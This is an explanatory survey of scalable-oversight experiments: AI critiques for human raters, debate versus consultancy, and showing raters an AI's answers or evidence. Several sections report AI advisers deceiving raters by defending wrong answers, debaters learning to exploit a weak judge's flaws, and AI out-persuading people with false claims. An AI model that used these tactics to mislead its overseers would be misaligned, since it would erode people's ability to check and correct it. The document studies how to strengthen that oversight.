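AI critiques added about as little. In four tests, people who saw two AI answers were right on 159 of 256 questions (62%), and people who also saw two AI critiques were right on 165 (64%). That difference could easily be luck. The critiques came from two older Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, so critiques from a current model might help more.

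Critics also invent errors, and a rater who believes an invented error will reject sound work. Suppose a critique of a correct answer lists four invented errors, and the rater independently has a 10% chance of believing each one. The rater then has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of rejecting the correct answer. GPT-4's lists of possible errors had this effect on freelancers who judged story summaries for Subbiah and colleagues. The freelancers flagged 42% of the faithful summaries.

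### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. For each text, three people worked alone and three saw up to eight AI critiques. In each group, one person judged an AI's summary, one an honest human summary, and one a human summary with a deliberately hidden flaw.

| Measure | Unaided | With AI critiques |
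|---|---|---|
| AI summaries in which people reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of AI summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Hidden flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

People with critiques reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the largest group concerned missing content. People also reported somewhat more flaws that were major or critical.

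The results on hidden flaws are the better evidence, since the experimenters knew what those flaws were. The gain of 18 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32. The natural flaws had no gold label, so some of the additional ones may not have been real.

The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, which suggests that people weren't just accepting whatever the AI wrote. But they made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary. All of these summaries were flawed, so the experiment can't measure how often critiques would lead people to reject a sound one.

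The task was also fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people understand such summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one.

### CriticGPT and bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues studied harder material. Their contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code. Some wrote a critique from scratch, and others started with one by CriticGPT that they could edit. The study used bugs that other contractors had inserted and natural bugs that someone had already caught in ChatGPT's code.

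| Who wrote the critique | Inserted bugs caught | Critiques covering all serious problems | Critiques with invented problems or nitpicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest | Fewest |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | No separate figure | About as many as CriticGPT alone | Between contractor and CriticGPT |
| CriticGPT alone | Most | More than ChatGPT | More than the team, fewer than ChatGPT |
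| ChatGPT alone | Far more than contractors | Fewer than CriticGPT | Most |

The paper doesn't print the percentages, but a chart shows that the models caught roughly 70% to 80% of the inserted bugs. Contractors working alone caught far fewer. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

Contractors working in teams with the model often deleted its comments and less often added their own. This removed some false alarms but didn't make the critiques more complete. According to the paper's abstract, teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone. If so, the gain in bugs caught came from the model.

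### When a preferred critique doesn't mean a better verdict

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is a preference rate. On natural bugs, other contractors preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to critiques written without it in 60.4% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. They preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unaided contractors' critiques 62.8% of the time, so editing by a person didn't make CriticGPT's critiques more popular.

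The contractors who compared critiques had a description of the known bug, so their preferences partly reflect whether a critique caught it. But they also considered length, style and general usefulness. McAleese and colleagues warn that preference rates can make a model look better than it is. A 60% preference rate could come from finding many more bugs or from describing the same ones more clearly.

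The researchers also tested accuracy directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming problem, only one of which passed its tests, and had 20 minutes to pick that one without running any code. Critiques didn't significantly improve their choices. The problems were so hard that the researchers had to generate many solutions to find a correct one. The critic was an early version that wrote only one critique of each solution, and it couldn't find the bugs either.

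In another test, CriticGPT criticised ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that gap must come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. A critic that flagged the worst answers would produce a gap even if nobody read its comments.

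### Professional developers with an AI review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic, in 12 small programs. Developers reviewed the code alone, started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), or started from a review that named every planted problem and appeared to come from an AI. Each condition had 24 reviews.

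| | Alone | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the review they received | None | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted problems in their final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code discussed, over all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With ChatGPT's review, developers reported about four more problems per program but no more of the planted ones. Two other developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3, and the planted problems averaged 2.2 while ChatGPT's additional ones averaged only 1.6. For example, ChatGPT suggested adding comments to code that was already clear but missed a bug that made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

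Developers working alone commented on different parts of a program, while those who started from an AI review mostly kept to the lines it had marked. The reviews saved no time, even when complete, because people still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

The finding that ChatGPT's review did not help people find more planted problems is imprecise. In the statistical model, the review multiplied the odds of finding a problem by 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.0. If the detection rate without help were 50%, the true rate with help could be anywhere from about 33% to 66%.

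The experiment also provides little evidence of whether developers over-relied on ChatGPT. They kept an average of 89% of its points, but most of these may have been valid, even if trivial. Nobody planted false comments to see whether the developers would remove them.

### Why the results differ

A simple formula explains much of the difference between these experiments. Suppose the critic names a share k of the errors, the rater accepts a share v of those comments, and the rater finds a share s of the errors that the critic missed. The detection rate is then

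D = kv + (1 − k)s

A critique therefore helps most when the critic finds much more than the unaided rater and the rater keeps searching.

In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT named 42% of the planted problems, while developers working alone found 50%. Developers who had ChatGPT's review also ended up with 50%. If they accepted 89% to 100% of its valid comments, they found only about 14% to 22% of the problems it had missed. Finding half of those would have raised their total to between 66% and 71%. The problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people as well, but the developers also discussed a narrower range of lines, which suggests that they searched less.

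Raters in the 2022 summary experiment also seem to have searched less when they had AI critiques. They found 50% more flaws than unaided raters, but they adopted about as many AI critiques as unaided raters wrote in total, so they must have written only about half as many of their own. However, unaided raters found just 27% of the hidden flaws, which left more room for a critic to help.

Results also depend on which bugs are tested. CriticGPT learned from inserted bugs, so a test on inserted bugs favours it. In McAleese and colleagues' data, the inserted bugs were also more severe and harder for people to spot than the natural ones. But a test on natural bugs that people have already caught leaves out the bugs they miss, where help would matter most.

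Current critics are far better than the one Tufano and colleagues used. The best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' 2026 test found 78% of real vulnerabilities. If developers accepted 89% of such a critic's valid comments and did no searching of their own, they would catch 69% of the vulnerabilities, well above the 50% that the 29 developers found alone. This is only an illustration, because the two sets of flaws are very different, but the 2024 result shouldn't be taken as a limit on what critiques can do.

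Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own, which would preserve the independent search. Developers may not like this. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten employees of a Swedish software company try two tools, one that presented an AI review at the start and one that only answered questions. The employees generally preferred the tool that started with a review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study didn't measure which tool helped them find more errors.

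Marking errors in advance may do less harm when the rater has to read everything anyway. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave raters translations in which an AI had marked possible errors. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, the ratings were as good as before, and the researchers found little sign that people followed the AI blindly. Part of the drop may be due to a larger number of marks, because the AI was set up to mark errors liberally.

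### Automated code review at OpenAI

AI critics were in everyday use by late 2025. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI reviewer that can read a whole project and run its code. It checks every proposed change at the company, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

The developers deliberately accepted a lower detection rate to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

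P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose missing a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. For a minor flaw that would waste only 6 minutes, the chance must be about 94%. This explains why a good reviewer might mention a possible security hole but leave out a probable typo.

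For training, Trębacz and colleagues recommend a different balance, in which an automatic checker catches as many errors as possible and false alarms matter less. For human raters, the best balance depends on whether they keep looking for errors themselves. If they assume that anything the reviewer doesn't flag is correct, they will miss every error it leaves out to avoid a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk for this reason.

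Developers change their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. The rate is 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% for those written by people. More than 80% of developers' reactions to the comments are positive. None of these figures measures accuracy, because a developer may act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one. OpenAI also reports that fewer changes now need bug fixes after merging, which would be better evidence, but it gives no numbers or comparison group.

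Developers have responded less favorably to other tools. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), they adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code.

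### How well specialists check AI criticisms

Two 2026 studies measured parts of the checking process, but neither compared people's detection rates with and without critiques. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They rated 82% to 86% of the criticisms by three AI models correct, compared with 92% for each paper's best human reviewer and 79% for its worst. The AI's correct criticisms were more often about something important.

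Checking the criticisms took 469 hours, or about seven minutes per judgement if we count the criticisms that two scientists judged. On those, the two agreed about correctness 86% of the time. Because most criticisms were correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, which gives a κ of only 0.28. So when a critic is usually right, even specialists often disagree about which of its comments are wrong.

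Adding more AI critics may not help much either. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two human reviewers, so a second AI would repeat much of what the first found.

In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted mistakes. They caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Overall they caught 44% of the mistakes, for a balanced accuracy of 67%, where chance is 50%, and a d′ of about 1.1.

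However, missing a mistake rarely changed the experts' own ratings. They revised their ratings in 21% of the 312 cases where the AI was wrong, and 17% of those revisions (about 11 cases) went in the wrong direction.

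## Debate between two advisers

Critics can invent errors as well as find them, and in the experiments on critiques nobody challenged them. In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers and attack each other's case, and the rater decides between them. When raters can't read the source, they are right more often after a good debate than after hearing one adviser who is wrong half the time. It is much less clear that debate beats simply asking the AI.

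### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. In its simplest form:

1. Two AIs see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making statements.
4. A human rater reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Each AI tries to maximise its chance of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

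After training, developers need only the answers from step 2. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If one AI falsely says that the hero of a story dies, the other can quote a line that contradicts it. An AI that expects to be caught does better by giving the true answer. If lying is not harder than refuting a lie, the same training would reward skilful lying.

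Most experiments with people test a narrow form of debate. Experimenters assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, then count how often raters choose correctly.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser is assigned one of the two answers at random and defends it throughout. The rater sees both answers, questions the adviser and chooses one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human approval, where the expert may be arguing for something false and the rater can't tell.

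### Hiding the text from the rater

These experiments need advisers who know more than the rater, and questions whose answers the experimenters know. Michael and colleagues used hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories averaging 6,300 tokens, and kept only the right option and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters could read the whole story, but raters saw only the arguments and the short passages debaters quoted. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could leave out awkward evidence but couldn't pass off invented quotations as real.

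Because the stories are fiction, raters had almost no background knowledge to use. In 91% of sessions they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

The resulting gap is an artificial one in information, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that hiding information leaves the rater's reasoning abilities intact. These raters could have answered most of the questions themselves by reading the story. But an AI that reasons better than its raters might make arguments they can't follow even with all the evidence. A text that both sides accept also makes some lies unusually easy to expose.

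### Short debates with the text in view

The first experiments found no benefit from debate, but their raters could see the story the questions were about. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. Fourteen freelance writers had argued for the right or the wrong answer in up to 500 characters and picked up to three short extracts as evidence. Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments didn't help. The writers had worked independently, so neither side could respond to the other's arguments or refute its false claims.

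In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group had writers rebut each argument. The raters were the better 16 of 32 freelancers. They had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. The researchers first set the rewards so that answering was worthwhile at 60% confidence, then raised the threshold to 75%.

| Confidence needed | Shown with the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, when they answered |
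|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Extracts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% | Extracts, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% | Extracts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% | Extracts, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The arguments made no significant difference. But raters in every row had the story and extracts chosen by both sides, so they had much of the evidence before anyone argued. The results show that arguments add little when raters already have good evidence, but not how debate works when raters depend on it for the evidence.

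### Human debaters and hidden stories

Michael and colleagues hid the stories completely from the raters. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and raters. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were researchers on the project and one was a master's student. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and consultants could write twice as much. The rater decided when to end each session. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human advisers.

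| Advisers | Sessions | Rater accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people debating | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debating itself | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy is only just significant (p = 0.04). The test treats the sessions as independent, though many shared raters or stories. The researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began, which should have favoured consultancy if practice helps raters.

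Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived raters 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the rater never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. GPT-4 was worse at deceiving raters. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because they noticed its clumsy lies but never quite lost their doubts when it was honest. The lack of any difference between debate and consultancy with GPT-4 may therefore be due more to the limits of AI in 2023 than to debate itself.

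The researchers also scored raters' confidence, using

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the rater finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the rater chose to continue. Saying "50–50" at once scores −1, while being 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3 before the charge for time. Raters averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. By this measure, they would have done better in those conditions to declare a tie at the start.

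### Stronger AI debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with better AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the system used the one that an AI judge rated most persuasive. The 21 human raters had passed a trial of how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They couldn't see the stories. Debates and consultancies each lasted three rounds and had a 900-word limit.

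Raters were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. They were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two options, though this was on a separate set of questions. Debate was significantly better than consultancy both when raters read a finished transcript and when they could question the advisers. Asking questions didn't make debates more useful.

Khan and colleagues had several raters judge each question. Combining their votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debates to between 95% and 98%. In 67% of the debates that individual raters judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, which better debaters might avoid.

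### Why the comparison matters

Suppose raters are right with probability R when a consultant defends the right answer and W when the consultant defends the wrong one. If the consultant is right a share q of the time, the raters' accuracy is

qR + (1 − q)W

In these experiments q is one half, so a rater who always defers (R = 1, W = 0) scores 50%, however accurate the AI's plain answers are. Raters who see a debate can score above 50% and still be no more accurate than those plain answers.

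In the study by Michael and colleagues, raters averaged 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with a single human consultant. They were right 60% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer. If half the consultants defended each answer, raters must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right one. At those rates, debate is more accurate than consultancy only if the consultant is right less than about 86% of the time. A rater could also match debate's accuracy by always deferring to an adviser who is right 84% of the time.

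In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the story chose the right answer 92.5% of the time. The question sets differed somewhat, but human raters would probably have been right more often by accepting that AI's answers than they were after a debate. Raters can't rely on this if the AI might be lying, which is the case debate is meant for. Debate's advantage over consultancy is evidence that an opponent protects raters from an adviser who defends a falsehood, but not that people who use a mostly honest AI should ask for a debate.

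Some studies instead compare debate with a rater's own unaided answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) did this with weaker AI models in place of human raters, on tasks that included mathematics, code, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. But on tasks with no hidden information, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the AI judge answer alone, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). That paper also cites *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which found, again with AI judges, that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

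A tougher comparison for debate is "double consultancy", in which the rater reads an argument for each answer but the advisers never respond to each other. Recchia and colleagues tested a similar condition and note that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in an earlier experiment. If double consultancy works as well as debate, the benefit comes from hearing both sides, and the rebuttals add nothing. Jain and colleagues also included a debate condition in their fact-checking work.

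### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested raters who already had opinions on the topic, unlike those in the story experiments. They judged 121 claims about COVID-19 that researchers had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the 68 raters had mainstream views on the disease and half had sceptical ones. Each rater judged a claim, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and judged it again. The advisers could cite sources, and the rater could question them.

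The paper's breakdown of the consultancies makes it possible to separate those with a right consultant from those with a wrong one.

| Advisers | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 448 | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant defending the right verdict | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant defending the wrong verdict | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| All consultancies | 448 | 61% | 60% |

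A consultant arguing for the wrong answer pushed people's accuracy well below chance, and debate prevented most of that harm. But people were more accurate after hearing a consultant argue for the right answer (84%) than after a debate (70%). By the formula above, a consultant who was right about 70% of the time would have done as well as the debates. Whether people do better with a debate than with a consultant on such claims therefore depends on how often GPT-4o is right about them when it isn't assigned a side.

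Debate raised accuracy by seven points both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. Consultancy lowered it from 63% to 56% in the mainstream group and raised it from 59% to 64% among sceptics. The difference between debate and consultancy was clear only in the mainstream group.

### Unfamiliar science, with nothing hidden

Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test, with 507 people in five experiments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the topics were developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters' advantage was that they knew more about the topics, not that they could read a text hidden from the participants. Each participant chose between two statements, read three rounds of debate with at most 100 words per turn, and chose again.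 By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, since its 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%, and it is not significantly higher than the consultancy group's 48.8%. Two other groups read debates in the same format before discussing them, which allows a firmer estimate. Across all 324 people, the debates raised accuracy from 48% to 59%, with an interval of about 53% to 64%.

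AI models did far better on the same claims without help. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 each got about 85% right, and Gemini 3 Flash got 93%. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved to 90% and Claude fell to 79%, though Claude's drop could be due to chance. People who asked one of these models would have been right much more often than those who read a debate. The researchers wrote the statements without checks by specialists, so some of the gold labels may be wrong.

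### Whether persuasion beats truth

The main objection to debate is that the better arguer may win regardless of who is right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a set of equations with choosing an immigration policy, where a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how a dishonest debater can also make an argument so complex that the honest debater can only guess which step is false, and so can't point the rater to it.

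Khan and colleagues tested the objection by varying how persuasive the AI advisers were. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill than its opponent did. More persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Human raters also did worse with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, though on different questions. These results favour debate, but they depend on verified quotations. The AI judges became less accurate when the researchers removed the quotations.

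None of these debaters had trained for long against the people judging them, so they may not have found the most effective ways to mislead them. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

AI is now probably more persuasive than the student debaters of 2023 were. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

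The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners also hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

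This is strong evidence about a single adviser, and it suggests that a modern AI consultant defending a false answer would mislead more people than the human consultants of 2023 did. It is much weaker evidence about debate, because nobody in these conversations argued the other side. The researchers measured changes of opinion on policies, which have no gold label, so the results can't show whether arguing for the truth gives a debater an advantage. Two copies of one AI would debate with equal skill and could produce the same amount of argument, but a strong AI and a person would not be evenly matched in these ways.

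A liar could still gain an advantage by making many false claims, if each takes fewer words to make than to refute. Most of the debate experiments had tight word limits, which would hide this problem. In a preliminary round, however, Khan and colleagues let debaters write 300 to 350 words per turn, and human accuracy after debates stayed between 86% and 92% in every round they ran. Both debaters could quote the short story they were arguing about, so refuting a false claim took few words.

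## Showing raters the AI's own answer and evidence

In a debate, the experimenter tells each adviser which side to take. A simpler aid is to show raters an AI's own answer, with or without its reasons, sources or confidence, and let them decide. Xu and colleagues used this kind of aid when they showed lay raters two suggested answers.

The aid can raise accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong, so its overall effect depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI is right a share q of the time, and aided raters are right with probability R when it is right and W when it is wrong. They beat the deference baseline, q, only if

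(1 − q)W > q(1 − R)

The left side is the share of answers where raters correct the AI, and the right side is the share where they wrongly overrule it. If the AI is right 75% of the time, raters must correct its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they overrule its right ones. At 90%, the rate must be more than nine times as high.

### People who chatted with a model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known positive result. Participants answered four-option questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. One set came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other came from QuALITY, where participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story.

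| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone by about ten points or more. But only five people worked on each of the two sets, and the researchers dropped the best one from each because these two scored 84% and 89% alone, more than the others averaged with the model. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which real raters don't. This seems to have mattered little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of their work with the model.

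The model also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. On MMLU, the group's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Participants said they had cross-examined the model, asked it for separate facts and looked for contradictions. Recchia and colleagues use the MMLU conversations to support a simpler explanation, that people deferred to the model whenever they didn't know the answer. People who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly, and accuracy was highest when people sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

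This evidence is indirect, because people probably ask more about harder questions, which they would get wrong more often anyway. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could produce the whole gain. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions could know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they took the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57.2% of those questions, they would score 75.6%, close to the actual 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the model was probably worse on questions that people found hard.

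The explanation fits QUALITY less well. There, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, and nobody knew the stories beforehand. The same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%. Participants reported asking the model for a quotation and then finding it in the story, so at least some were checking its answers. This kind of checking may stay useful for longer as models improve.

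### Reading arguments for both answers first

Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question an AI about subjects they knew little about. The group's accuracy fell short of the 75% it would have reached by always accepting the AI's answers. People corrected the AI's wrong answers at about 2.1 times the rate at which they overruled its right ones, but they needed a ratio above 3 to beat 75%.

Half of the participants read two short arguments by the AI, one for each answer, before questioning it. The researchers hoped this would counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

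| Group | Accuracy (95% interval) | Compared with the AI's 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned the AI only | 69% (65% to 73%) | Significantly lower |
| Read both arguments, then questioned the AI | 73% (69% to 77%) | No significant difference |

The arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the AI's answer was wrong and didn't clearly reduce it when the answer was right, but this comparison wasn't planned in advance. The arguments also made people less willing to follow the AI. After the conversation, the odds people gave the AI's answer had typically risen fivefold among those who hadn't read the arguments and threefold among those who had.

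In 40 of the 72 cases where people corrected the AI, they had got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. The model was GPT-3.5, which contradicted itself easily. This approach would fail against an AI that is consistently wrong or lies competently. Telling some participants they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

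### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

Participants in the first experiment couldn't look anything up. In the second, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers much better conditions. Each person answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks, in four steps:

1. They gave a probability for each option.
2. They read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received six AI-written questions to research.
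3. They gave a new probability.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching online without using AI, then gave a final probability.

GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. People with the research questions ended at 73% accuracy, and people without them at 74%. After about 16 hours of research each, people were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

When GPT-4 was wrong, doing research made people more confident in its answer on average. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias. Many participants said they trusted the AI's answer more because they had found nothing against it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

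Some of that increase may have been reasonable. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding none should then raise a person's confidence in the AI from 75% to about 80%, even though some answers with no contradiction found are wrong. The more basic problem is that the searches seldom found the contradictions. Specialists thought that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 wrong answers would steer a non-specialist towards the truth.

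The research questions may even have made people do slightly worse. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received them scored 72%, compared with 74% for those who didn't. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and relaxed the rules on how to spend the 20 minutes. The second wave had only 39 people, so it's hard to tell whether these changes were the reason.

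Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more (a standard deviation of 12 points, against 4 for the people who saw only GPT-4's answers). Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people with AI help, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern is consistent with GPT-4's answers pulling both strong and weak researchers towards GPT-4's own score of 75%.

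### Evidence without a verdict

If the AI's conclusion misleads people, one remedy is to hide it and show only the evidence the AI found. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict.

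The researchers compared eight displays of this output, a debate condition with two fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts, and no aid. Each condition had its own group of about 72 people. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly, fewer than people did without aid.

| Shown to raters | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
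|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Only the display with search results and quotations significantly raised overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also caused overreliance. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was lower with a verdict alone, but the difference was not statistically clear. Showing opposing fact-checks avoided overreliance but didn't help when the AI was right, possibly because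 people ignored such a long display.

The quotations probably helped because people could judge them for themselves, even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. It is less certain that they do no harm when the AI is wrong than that they help when it is right, because a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed in groups of this size.

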